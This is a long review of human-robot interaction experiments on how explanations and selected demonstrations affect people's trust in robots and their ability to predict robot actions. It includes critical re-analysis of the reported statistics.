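People decide whether to rely on a robot's recommendation after they receive it, but they have to predict it beforehand. Someone who knows that the robot's camera can't detect gunmen can predict that the robot will probably declare a building safe when the gunmen inside are quiet. A rule to ignore recommendations made with less than 75% confidence doesn't help with that prediction, but it may lead to equally good decisions about when to wear protective gear.

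A 2018 follow-up, *Is It My looks?* by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, provides some evidence that people can have one of these abilities without the other. In the study, 61 people at a US military school completed eight simulated missions, each with what they believed was a new robot. Each robot was correct on 80% of the buildings, and some gave a confidence figure. After each mission, participants had to name the parts that needed repair.

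Showing the robot's confidence raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 85.1% and self-rated understanding from 2.75 to 3.65 out of 7. But scores for naming the faulty parts fell from 0.414 to 0.275 out of 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who saw the confidence figure relied on it, while people without it had to work out what was wrong. Naming a faulty part tests some of the mental model needed to predict the robot's recommendations, but not prediction itself. None of the scouting experiments described here asked people to predict a recommendation. In an experiment with a bottle-opening robot, trust ratings and prediction scores diverged.

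The follow-up also shows why the share of advice people follow is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. People shown the confidence figure followed 78.9% of the advice, compared with 89.3% without it. The researchers take 78.9% being close to the robot's 80% accuracy as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But someone who ignored a random fifth of the advice would also follow 80% of it and be correct only 68% of the time. The same calculation as before implies that people with the figure ignored about two thirds of the robot's wrong advice, while people without it ignored almost none.

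*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) distinguishes two errors that a single percentage can't separate: misuse, which is relying on a robot for a task it does badly, and disuse, which is failing to rely on it for a task it does well.

Researchers call this share compliance, and they can still record it without interrupting the task. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) uses one simple measure, whether a person follows the robot's advice at the first building. The scouting task suits such measures because researchers can script the sensor readings. Any difference in outcomes between participants then comes from their own choices, as *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) explains.

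Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, compared two measures of behavior with the trust ratings of 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. Trust correlated only weakly with the share of advice people followed (0.28 at most). It correlated better with the share of correct decisions they made, and that correlation rose from 0.26 after the first mission to 0.54 after the third. The people who trusted the robot most had ignored its wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one, so counting compliance alone would misread their first choice as distrust.

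### Attention and trust over time

The scouting robot gave new information at every building. Other explanations state a fixed fact about the robot, which people may eventually learn by watching it. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested one such explanation with 60 people and a physical robot, a small tracked machine called Cozmo. The robot drove across three large grid maps for about a minute each. Participants played the video game Snake while it drove, and had to press a button if it entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on the space map. Half were told that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares.

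The researchers used game performance to measure how much attention people could spare from the robot. On the first two maps, people with the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often, but this advantage disappeared by the third map. They were no slower to report the robot's errors than people without the explanation. The questionnaires showed no overall effect of the explanation on trust, so the small change in attention would have gone unnoticed without the game.

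The evidence that the effect fades is fairly weak. The effect of the explanation varied significantly from map to map, but the differences on individual maps were not significant. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the third map may have needed less explanation. Fading is still plausible, because a person can learn from a few runs that a robot usually avoids comets. Watching the scout, however, would not tell its teammate what the robot's microphone picked up in the next building.

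An explanation can also take time to have an effect. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a simulated robot that refused to help halfway through and returned 30 seconds later. The robot told half of them only "I'm busy" and told the others that it couldn't come yet because it had to help someone leave the building. This refusal differs from a failed action because the robot hadn't made a mistake that it needed to repair.

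| Mean trust (1–10) | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to prevent the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely in the group that received one, and the difference at the end was significant. A longer questionnaire, which participants answered before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that the reason helped. Trust fell by 6.35 points in the group without a reason and 5.79 in the group with one. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. The messages also differed in politeness and length, so the recovery can't be attributed to the reason alone.

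The robot's reason revealed part of its policy, that evacuating people comes before fighting fires. A player could have used that to predict another refusal, but the robot refused only once, and the researchers measured trust rather than prediction. They also couldn't measure whether players relied on the robot by choice, because some fires required its help. Players knew about the evacuation only from the robot's message, so an invented excuse might have restored their trust just as well.

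## A bottle-opening robot explained by symbols, forces or text

Unlike the scouting experiments, *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured prediction as well as trust. Every group watched the same videos of a physical robot opening medicine bottles, with a different explanation or none. The format with the lowest trust rating still seems to have helped people predict what the robot would do.

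Many medicine bottles have a safety cap that turns only while someone pushes it down or pinches it. A camera barely picks up the push, so robots and people both find it hard to learn from video how to open the bottle.

### Learning from a glove

Demonstrators wore a glove with 26 force sensors and 15 motion sensors. They opened bottles 64 times: 29 times with a plain cap, 23 with a push-and-twist cap and 12 with a pinch-and-twist cap.

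The robot, a two-armed Baxter, could not copy these recordings directly. Its gripper supplies only four numbers (its position and the force in three directions), compared with 80 for the human hand. The researchers therefore trained a neural network with three parts:

- The first part compresses the hand's 80 numbers into eight.
- The second converts the gripper's four numbers into the same eight. It learned to do this from pairs of moments when the human and the robot had each just completed the same action.
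- The third takes those eight numbers and the current action, and gives a probability for each possible next action.

The network, which Edmonds and colleagues call the haptic (touch) model, in effect estimates what a demonstrator would do next if their hand felt the forces on the gripper. It calculates p(next action | forces, current action), so it has no record of earlier steps, and its inputs don't distinguish a first push from a third.

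A second component, the symbolic planner, handles the order of actions. The researchers labelled each demonstration as a sequence of named actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. An algorithm then found a compact grammar that could generate those sequences. The grammar determines which actions can follow which, and with what probability. The planner uses it to calculate p(next action | all actions so far, grammar). It doesn't use force data, so on its own it chooses between pushing and pinching at random, in the proportions it has learned.

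A parser combines the two. Qi, Jia and Zhu designed it to label what people are doing in videos and predict what they will do next (*Generalized Earley Parser*, 2018). Edmonds and colleagues adapted it to choose a robot's actions. The robot's policy is to take the most probable action given the forces, the actions so far and the grammar.

### One step of the parser

The supplement to the 2019 paper illustrates the parser with a small grammar. Every sequence starts with a grasp. The next action is a push with probability 0.6 or a pinch with probability 0.4, followed by a twist and a pull. Edmonds's doctoral thesis, *Learning How and Why* (2021), includes the intermediate values.

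The network in the example has produced six readings, each with a probability for every action. Grasp gets 0.6 in the first two readings, pinch gets 0.6 in the next two and twist gets 0.6 in the last two. Every other probability is 0.1.

To choose between push and pinch as the second action, the parser accounts for each reading at which that action might have started. For each starting point, it multiplies the probability that every earlier reading was a grasp by the probability of the new action. It then adds these products and multiplies the sum by the grammar's probability.

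| Second action starts at reading | Probability of grasp until then | Push | Pinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | × 0.1 = 0.060 | × 0.1 = 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.36 | × 0.1 = 0.036 | × 0.6 = 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.036 | × 0.1 = 0.004 | × 0.6 = 0.022 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.004 | × 0.1 = 0.0004 | × 0.1 = 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.100 | 0.298 |
| Total × grammar | | × 0.6 = **0.060** | × 0.4 = **0.119** |

Pinch scores about twice as high as push, even though the grammar alone favours push. The parser continues along the pinch branch and settles on "grasp, pinch, twist", with a probability of 0.033. (The published caption gives the answer as "grasp, pinch, pull", but the grammar doesn't allow that sequence, and 0.033 is the value for "grasp, pinch, twist" in the accompanying table.)

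The calculation is easier when a robot is choosing its own actions, because Edmonds and colleagues set the probability of each action it has already completed to 1. With the grasp certain and one force reading that favours pinch, the same numbers would give 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for push and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for pinch. If the forces fitted both actions equally well, the action with the higher probability in the grammar would score higher. An action that the grammar rules out scores zero whatever the force reading.

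The robot tried to open five bottles, two of which were not in the demonstrations, 31 times each. With the parser, it succeeded significantly more often than with the symbolic planner or the haptic model alone. Those two did not differ significantly overall. The symbolic planner was slightly better on the plain cap, while the haptic model was better on the pinch-and-twist cap, where the robot has to squeeze particular points on the lid.

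### What the five groups saw

The participants were 150 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 30 in each group. Everyone first watched two videos of the robot with the same bottle, one in which it opened the bottle and one in which it failed. The groups differed in what they saw alongside the videos:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Video only | None |
| Symbolic | A panel showing the planner's choice of named actions, updated as the robot moved |
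| Haptic | A picture of the gripper, also updated live, whose palm turned from green to red as the force increased |
| Both | The symbolic and haptic panels together |
| Text | A short summary at the end of each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed |

In one summary, the reason given for the robot's success was "I pushed on the cap three times and twisted the cap twice". The researchers wrote the summaries from the robot's action plan, whereas the panels showed the output of the robot's own models.

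Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new video of the robot opening the same bottle. The video came in segments, each ending after one more action, and participants had to choose the next action from eight options: push, pinch, pull, twist, grasp, ungrasp, move the arm to the grasping position, or nothing. Nobody saw an explanation during this phase, so it tested what people had learned from the first two videos. Random guessing would score 0.125.

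### Trust and prediction scores

The supplement gives the mean and standard deviation (SD) for each group. The last two columns below, calculated from those figures, show how far each group's mean is from the video-only mean, in units of the typical spread between individuals.

| Group | Trust, mean (SD) | Prediction accuracy, mean (SD) | Standardised difference in trust | Standardised difference in prediction |
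|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 (16.8) | 0.481 (0.176) | – | – |
| Both panels | 82.6 (17.5) | 0.644 (0.202) | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Symbolic | 81.9 (17.4) | 0.641 (0.228) | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Haptic | 75.7 (16.2) | 0.541 (0.231) | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Text | 70.1 (22.7) | 0.593 (0.218) | −0.08 | 0.57 |

The five groups differed significantly in both trust (p = 0.026) and prediction (p = 0.017). Edmonds and colleagues then compared the groups in pairs. People who saw both panels (p = 0.002), the symbolic panel alone (p = 0.004) or the text (p = 0.036) predicted better than the video-only group. People who saw both panels or the symbolic panel alone also trusted the robot more than the video-only group did (p = 0.019 and 0.027, respectively) and more than the text group did (p = 0.022 and 0.030). No other pair differed significantly on either measure.

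The researchers compared the five groups in ten pairs for each measure, using the usual 5% significance threshold for every pair. A strict correction for ten comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.5%. Only the better predictions with the symbolic panel and with both panels would pass it. The benefit of named steps for prediction is therefore the best-supported result, and the other pairwise results, including all those for trust, are more tentative.

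### Low trust and better predictions

The text group had the lowest mean trust, but it predicted the robot's actions with accuracy 11 percentage points higher than the video-only group. The symbolic group's trust was 11.8 points higher than the text group's, but its prediction accuracy was only about five percentage points higher, and that difference was not significant. A designer who chose among these formats by trust rating would reject text as no better than giving no explanation.

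This divergence appears in only one format, since the symbolic panel and the two panels together did best on both measures. The text group's low rating is also imprecise. With 30 people per group, the data are compatible with text lowering trust by about 12 points or raising it by about nine.

Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because they assume that people trust a robot more if they can predict it. But a person could perfectly predict a robot that drops every bottle and still not trust it to open one. The results for text are easier to interpret if we keep the two measures separate. The summary told people something about the robot's routine without making them more confident that it could do the job.

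The higher trust in the symbolic group is not obviously an improvement. Everyone had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, so no group had better evidence about how often it succeeds. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that watching the plan unfold made the robot's decisions seem rational, but a robot with a sensible plan and a weak grip could give the same impression.

They also conclude that an explanation should keep pace with the robot's movements to earn trust and help people predict what the robot will do. The text group's results are evidence against the claim about prediction, because that group improved even though its explanation arrived after the robot had finished. Timing may matter more for trust. In LeMasurier (2024), people trusted a robot system that predicted and explained problems in advance more than one that explained failures afterwards. But the ability to predict problems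 could have earned that extra trust by itself.

The experiment doesn't show that text is a poor format in general, because the text appeared later than the symbolic panel, was shorter, and listed the key actions without their order. A caption that named each action as it happened would be very close to a symbolic panel. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), people watching videos of a robot predicted its next movement correctly about 88% of the time when text signalled it, compared with about 14% without a signal, though they could see the text when they answered.

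The trust result has reached more readers than the prediction result. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, by Edmonds and his co-author Yixin Zhu, reports that the text summary produced no more trust than the video alone, and presents this as a sign that people prefer step-by-step explanations. The experiment measured trust rather than preference, however, and the article does not mention that the text group made better predictions.

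Later studies offer mixed evidence on how closely people's opinions follow their performance. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), the explanation's format affected how predictable people thought a system was, while the system's randomness affected how well they predicted it. Still, people who found the system more predictable made somewhat more correct predictions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that explainability correlated with both trust and performance, but it measured performance by how well people answered multiple-choice questions with a virtual agent's help. Someone can do that well without being able to predict the agent.

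Other researchers still compare formats by asking people for their opinions. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people who shared control with a robot rated visual feedback higher than auditory feedback for understanding the robot's plan and for trust.

### Why the haptic panel added so little

Adding the haptic panel to the symbolic one raised prediction accuracy by 0.3 percentage points (0.01 standard deviations) and trust by 0.7 points (0.04 standard deviations). The margin of error on the accuracy difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The haptic panel alone was not significantly better than no explanation on either measure.

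Edmonds and colleagues suggest the reason may be that information about forces is too tedious and doesn't make the robot look like a rational agent. Confusion about the display is unlikely to explain it, because of the 163 students they recruited, they excluded the 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the haptic panel.

Another possible explanation is the design of the test. People could have learned from the haptic panel that the robot twists the cap once it senses a certain resistance, but they couldn't have used that knowledge in the test, because resistance isn't visible in plain video. A co-worker with a live force display might benefit from it. The haptic panel also showed only what the gripper sensed, so people had to work out for themselves how a red palm led to the next action, whereas the symbolic panel named the action.

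The forces were still essential to the robot, especially for the pinch-and-twist cap. Edmonds and colleagues emphasise that what makes a robot perform well differs from what makes a good explanation. This difference can make an explanation less faithful. In the parsing example, the robot pinches because the forces outweigh the grammar's bias towards pushing. A symbolic panel can show that the robot chose to pinch, but it leaves out the evidence that decided the choice. People can use such a panel to predict the robot's usual routine, but it gives them little help in predicting when the robot will depart from it.

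*Immersive Explainability* (2025) uses the comparison between live visualisations and text summaries to justify showing a mobile robot's saliency data continuously in virtual reality. The 2019 results only partly support that choice, because the haptic panel was also live but did not significantly improve trust or prediction.

### Learning a routine or a policy

Edmonds's thesis includes an action sequence from the materials shown to participants. The robot approaches the bottle, then grasps, pushes, twists, ungrasps and moves. It repeats the last five actions, then grasps and pushes a third time and pulls off the cap. A person who had learned only the five-action loop would correctly predict 12 of the 13 actions that follow the approach, missing only the final pull.

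If the test video followed a similar sequence, even the best groups, at 64%, were some way from mastering the loop. They made about two more correct predictions out of 13 than the video-only group. Vocabulary may explain some of this advantage, because the symbolic panel and the answer options both used names such as "push" and "twist" for the robot's actions. People who saw only the video had to realise for themselves that the robot was pushing. The text summary also named both actions, which may be why it helped despite being so short. Because it gave the number of each, a careful reader could work out that the third push would not lead to another twist.

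A prediction test on a fixed routine can't distinguish understanding the policy from remembering the routine. The policy also determines what the robot does if the cap slips, or if a new bottle needs a pinch instead of a push, but participants didn't have to predict either. They had seen the robot fail once, but the test video showed only a success, so the experiment doesn't show whether any explanation helped people anticipate a failure. Participants also watched the robot on a screen, minutes after seeing the explanation, and didn't have to hand it a bottle or avoid its arm.

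A later game in the same thesis comes closer to testing knowledge of a policy. Participants oversaw a team of simulated robot scouts and accepted or rejected their proposals. Some participants also estimated how much weight the scouts gave to each of several goals, which amounts to estimating the reward function behind their policy. In results from 35 people, those who received explanations came closer to the true weights as the game went on than those who saw only the proposals.

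## Teaching people a policy through selected demonstrations

Watching a robot repeat one routine, as the students in the bottle experiment did, does little to help a co-worker predict what it will do in new situations. Lee and colleagues instead choose a few demonstrations from which people can work out the robot's reward function. They have tested this in a series of online experiments where people watch a simulated robot's choices and then predict its route on new maps.

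### From a choice of route to an inequality

An observer may know that the delivery robot loses one point for every step, but not how much it loses for crossing mud. If the robot avoids a square of mud by taking a detour that adds two steps, the observer can conclude, assuming that the robot maximises its reward, that the penalty for mud is at least two points. Otherwise the robot would have driven through. If it drives through rather than take a detour that adds four steps, the penalty is at most four points. Inferring rewards from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

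To write it as mathematics, count how often each feature occurs along a route and collect the counts in a vector, μ. The reward for the route is then w · μ, where w holds the weights. The robot chose its route over the alternative, so that route must earn at least as much:

w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

| What the robot does | Difference in mud squares | Difference in steps | Inequality | If each step costs 1 |
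|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a two-step detour | −1 | +2 | −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0 | Mud costs at least 2 |
| Drives through to avoid a four-step detour | +1 | −4 | w_mud − 4w_step ≥ 0 | Mud costs at most 4 |

These two limits are enough to predict that the robot will drive through the mud if a detour takes six extra steps, because the penalty for mud is at most four points. They don't settle what it will do if the detour takes three extra steps. It will drive through if the penalty is 2.5 points and go round if it is 3.5. At the robot's true penalty of three points, both routes give the same reward, so even someone who knew the weights couldn't say which it would take.

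More demonstrations can narrow the range of possible penalties. Suppose the direct route crosses three squares of mud and each extra step loses the robot one point. A robot with a penalty of three points per square would lose nine points by driving through the mud, so it would take a detour that adds eight steps but not one that adds ten. The first choice shows that the penalty is at least 8/3 (2.67) points per square, and the second shows that it is at most 10/3 (3.33).

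Demonstrations reveal only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling all of them would leave every route unchanged. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the weights. With three features, the possible weights then form the surface of a sphere, and each inequality rules out part of it. The remaining area measures how much a learner still doesn't know.

### Picking a small set

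Choosing the demonstrations is a problem in machine teaching, which assumes a particular way that a student learns and looks for the smallest set of examples that will teach them a particular thing. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, *Set Cover Optimal Teaching*, does this for a student who reasons perfectly by inverse reinforcement learning. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used the algorithm to choose policy summaries.

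The algorithm converts every possible demonstration into inequalities and discards any inequality that the others already imply. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities, until none are left. If the available maps have one square of mud and detours of two, four, six or eight steps, it picks the two-step and four-step maps. The other two show only that the penalty for mud is at most six or eight points, which already follows from the four-step map.

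A perfect reasoner would need only the demonstrations the algorithm chooses, but people need more. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave 54 people two or three demonstrations for each of three tasks. People who saw the algorithm's choices predicted 61% of the robot's routes correctly, while those who saw moderately informative demonstrations predicted 65% and those who saw the least informative ones predicted 67%. The differences were not significant, but people rated demonstrations that contained more information as less informative.

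In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues showed 108 people five demonstrations per task, varying how much the maps changed from one demonstration to the next and how many irrelevant objects they contained. When consecutive maps looked alike and had little clutter, people predicted 45% of the difficult routes correctly, compared with 31% when the maps were dissimilar and cluttered. This makes sense, because if only one mud square has moved, it must be why the robot changed course. Arranging the demonstrations from easy to hard worked no better than the reverse. People who saw only highly informative demonstrations did best on difficult tests, possibly because those tests resembled what they had just watched. If so, some people may have been copying routes rather than inferring rewards.

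### Allowing for what the learner expects

The standard method compares the robot's route with alternatives that differ in a single action, after which the robot resumes its best behaviour. Some of these alternatives make little sense, such as a route that first avoids mud and later crosses it. A person is more likely to imagine the robot taking a completely different route. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the method to allow for this:

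1. Sample several sets of weights that fit everything the learner has seen so far.
2. For each set of weights and each map, work out which route the learner would expect.
3. Convert the difference between the expected route and the robot's actual route into an inequality.
4. Show the demonstration that would rule out the most weights, then start again.

After seeing the two-step detour, for example, a learner knows that the penalty for mud is at least two points but might think it is ten. They would then expect the robot to take a four-step detour as well, so seeing it drive through the mud instead is informative.

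Lee and colleagues also tried introducing the features gradually, which they call feature scaffolding. The robot first shows how it weighs mud against steps, then recharging its battery against steps, and finally all three together. They tested combinations of the two ideas in four groups, recruiting 54 people for each, and excluded four of the 216 for very poor performance. Everyone watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three simulated tasks and then predicted six new routes per task.

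| Share of routes predicted correctly | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Standard method, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Learner's expectations | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Learner's expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Allowing for the learner's expectations made no significant difference to predictions overall. It raised the share of correct predictions on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. It also made learning more effortful. Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on predictions, perceived informativeness or effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for people to benefit from being introduced to them gradually.

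Only the group that saw surprising demonstrations without feature scaffolding, the gradual introduction of features, did worse on easy tests. Scaffolding may therefore help when demonstrations are hard to understand, even though it had no effect on average. But in two of the tasks, the researchers also gave the low-scoring group somewhat less informative demonstrations so that every group would see the same number, and this could explain its low score.

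### What makes a prediction difficult

The clearest result of the 2022 study was that the researchers could tell in advance which routes people would find hard to predict. They measured the overlap between the weights a learner might have in mind and the weights that would produce the correct route, and routes with less overlap were harder to predict.

Suppose a learner thinks each mud square takes away between two and four points and considers every value in that range equally likely. A map with one mud square and a six-step detour is easy because every value leads to the correct prediction. On a map with three mud squares and an eight-step detour, only values above 2.67, or two thirds of the range, lead to the correct prediction.

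People predicted 86% of the easy routes correctly, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were also less confident about harder tests (a correlation of −0.36). In 2021, a simpler version of the measure that ignored what the learner might believe had separated the tests about as well (89%, 68% and 36%). The evidence supports measuring difficulty in this way, but it doesn't show that modelling the learner's beliefs improves the measure.

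Lee and colleagues calculated each test's difficulty by assuming that people had learned only whether each feature was good or bad for the robot, not how good or bad it was. A person could probably pass an easy test after learning very little, so good scores on easy tests are weak evidence of teaching. A factory that wanted to check whether its workers understood a robot would need to include hard tests. No group made predictions without seeing demonstrations, so the study can't show how much the teaching contributed to scores, even on the harder tests.

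### Testing people as they learn

A fixed sequence of demonstrations continues even if the learner has not understood the earlier ones. In the 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues added tests between demonstrations and used the learners' answers to choose what to show next.

A particle filter tracks the learner's beliefs. It holds a large collection of guesses, called particles, about the weights the learner has in mind, and gives each one a probability. When the learner sees a demonstration or answers a test, the filter lowers the probability of guesses that conflict with it, with larger reductions for guesses that fit less well. It also replaces improbable guesses with new ones near the probable ones.

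A simple version has only three guesses about the learner, who may think the penalty for mud is one, three or five points. In this example, a guess loses four fifths of its probability whenever it conflicts with an event, and the filter then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Event | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The robot takes a two-step detour | 9% | 45% | 45% |
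| The robot drives through to avoid a four-step detour | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| The learner wrongly predicts a four-step detour | 9% | 45% | 45% |

The wrong answer returns the probabilities to their values before the second demonstration, so the system should teach the upper limit on the penalty for mud again.

The researchers compared three teaching methods, each with 68 people after two exclusions. The first group saw only demonstrations selected in advance with the 2022 method. The second group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they got it wrong. The third group had all of this, but a wrong answer also led to an extra demonstration and further tests until they got one right. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same for all three groups: 11 for a delivery task and 22 for a harder task in which the robot could fetch a skateboard to travel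 with less effort.

Participants then predicted six new routes per task. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full programme. The 43% reduction from demonstrations alone to the full programme was statistically significant. The group with tests and corrections did not differ significantly from either of the others.

Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, where the full programme reduced regret from 0.62 to 0.33. For deliveries, the averages imply a smaller fall, from about 0.22 to 0.15. This pattern is plausible because people can judge a mud detour with a single comparison, whereas predicting whether the robot will fetch the skateboard requires them to weigh the trip to reach it against the effort it saves over the rest of the journey.

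The result is good evidence for combining demonstrations with practice and correction, but weaker evidence for the particle filter. Tests and corrections alone achieved almost three quarters of the reduction in average regret, and no group received extra lessons chosen without the filter. People could tell which robot they understood better, rating their understanding at 3.90 out of 5 for deliveries and 3.34 for the skateboard, but the teaching method had no significant effect on these ratings.

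### Explaining answers and correcting mistakes

Teachers often ask students to explain their reasoning or to find the mistake in a wrong solution. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Rithika Narayan's thesis of May 2025, applied both techniques to demonstrations of a robot's policy. Its 39 participants learned versions of the delivery and skateboard tasks online, using the lessons from the 2024 experiment. The three groups differed only in the tests they took between demonstrations:

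- The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's route.
- The 13 people in the self-explanation group predicted the route and explained their prediction in writing.
- The 12 people in the erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake, then gave the correct route and their reasons for it.

Everyone saw the correct route after a wrong answer. Narayan took the erroneous examples from the most common wrong answers in the 2024 data. One candidate was a route that cuts through mud when a two-step detour would have been better, which suggests that the person thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes another kind of bad example, in which the robot demonstrates the route with the lowest reward. That would teach people that mud is bad, but a common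 mistake better teaches how bad it is, because the mistake lies close to the point at which the robot would choose a different route.

The participants took one prediction test immediately after the lessons, and 30 of them returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second. Neither technique produced a significant difference in correct predictions or regret on either test, in the change between the tests, or in ratings of understanding and mental effort (the smallest of the eight p-values was 0.23). From the first test to the second, the self-explanation and erroneous-example groups improved slightly on average and the control group got slightly worse. These data are too weak to support the thesis's suggestion that both techniques help people remember a policy. Only eight people from the self-explanation group returned, and the thesis estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per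 group, and perhaps 40.

The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, while only two mostly referred back to earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about costs also tended to predict better, although the other groups were very small. These results support the assumption that people can learn from demonstrations by inferring rewards. However, the experimenters had told participants which features affected the score, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that introducing their tasks this way may have encouraged people to reason about costs. A worker who has to work out which features affect a robot's choices might be more inclined to base predictions on copying what they have seen.

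### Choosing moments by importance

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects clips of important moments without modelling how a viewer learns. Many learning systems estimate each action's Q-value, the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. HIGHLIGHTS treats a moment as important if the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is large.

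Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar idea. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one. The two measures can disagree, as these invented values for an assembly arm show:

| Situation | Wait | Fetch a part | Put the part back | Hold out the part | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
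| A hand is in the arm's path | 10 | 9 | 9 | −50 | 60 | 15.5 |
| The assembler is reaching for the part | −20 | −20 | −20 | 10 | 30 | 22.5 |

HIGHLIGHTS would select the first situation because one action there is disastrous, while the critical-states measure would score the second higher because only one action there is right.

Neither measure is designed to find the decisions that reveal a reward function. When the delivery robot takes a two-step detour around mud with a three-point penalty, it gains only one point over driving through. A method that looks for decisions where a mistake would lose many points would probably skip this one. But a person needs to see close decisions like this to learn where the robot switches from one choice to the other.

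Demonstrations of important moments may be more useful for deciding when to intervene. Huang and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars, one of which had trained for longer and could handle some traffic situations that the other couldn't. Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each car in ten critical states, in ten random states or in a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control of the worse car than of the better one. The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

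Deciding whether to take control comes closer to a prediction test than rating trust does, because the decision depends on what a person thinks the car will do, although they don't have to say what they expect. People may also take control when they don't need to. In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour took control in a situation like one the program had handled well.

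The Pong experiment also suggests that people find it hard to notice when a critical state is missing from the program's list. Participants' trust fell sharply if the program made a wrong move in a critical state, but did not fall significantly if the list left one out, even though the omission implied that the program would miss certain balls. This is a serious limitation, because the method selects critical states using the robot's own estimates. If a robot hasn't learned that a crossing pedestrian matters, its summary will leave the pedestrian out.

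Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, writing in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues), object that selecting demonstrations by importance ignores what the viewer already believes. They prefer to show actions that the robot is likely to take but the viewer doesn't expect. If an action is 90% likely under the robot's true rewards and 30% likely on average under the viewer's probable beliefs, it scores 3 (90 divided by 30). They report that this improves a simulated learner's estimate of the rewards. The result is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't test whether the method helps people.

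### Pictures of a trajectory

Clips take time to watch, so *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) reduces a run to a sequence of still pictures. A neural network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers. An algorithm then groups frames that are close together in appearance and time, and the network reconstructs one typical picture for each group. Viewers can see these pictures in order along a slider or as points on a map, where similar situations appear near each other.

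Nine people with a background in computer science but no expertise in reinforcement learning tried the pictures for five Atari games. They watched an animation of a program playing and had to find the matching run among six, shown either as picture chains or as full animations. Accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between the formats. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the pictures preserve the important information, but nine people are too few to rule out a sizeable loss. Matching is also easier than prediction, because a person can compare the images without knowing why the program moved as it did. Most participants found the slider useful, but they were divided on the map.

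Designers can add saliency maps to clips or pictures to mark what the robot was responding to. Without such help, viewers have to guess which of the many things shown mattered.

### From grid worlds to physical robots

All the experiments on inferring rewards used grid worlds, in which a simulated robot moves from square to square on a small map. In Narayan's study, the delivery map was four squares by three and the skateboard map six by five. The researchers replaced mud and other objects with coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects. This control makes the experiments less like a workplace, where people would guess that a robot avoids mud before seeing it do so.

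On a grid without diagonal moves, two routes between the same squares always differ by an even number of steps, so the undecided three-step detour never occurs. A physical robot's detour can be any length, so workers would encounter such borderline cases.

The simulated robots also always took the best route, so every inequality was true. Suppose a physical robot with a mud penalty of three points fails to detect a patch and drives through it when the detour is only one step. An observer using the same reasoning would conclude that the mud penalty is at most one point, and would make wrong predictions about other routes. To avoid this, the observer would have to know that the robot had made a mistake, which the demonstration alone doesn't show.

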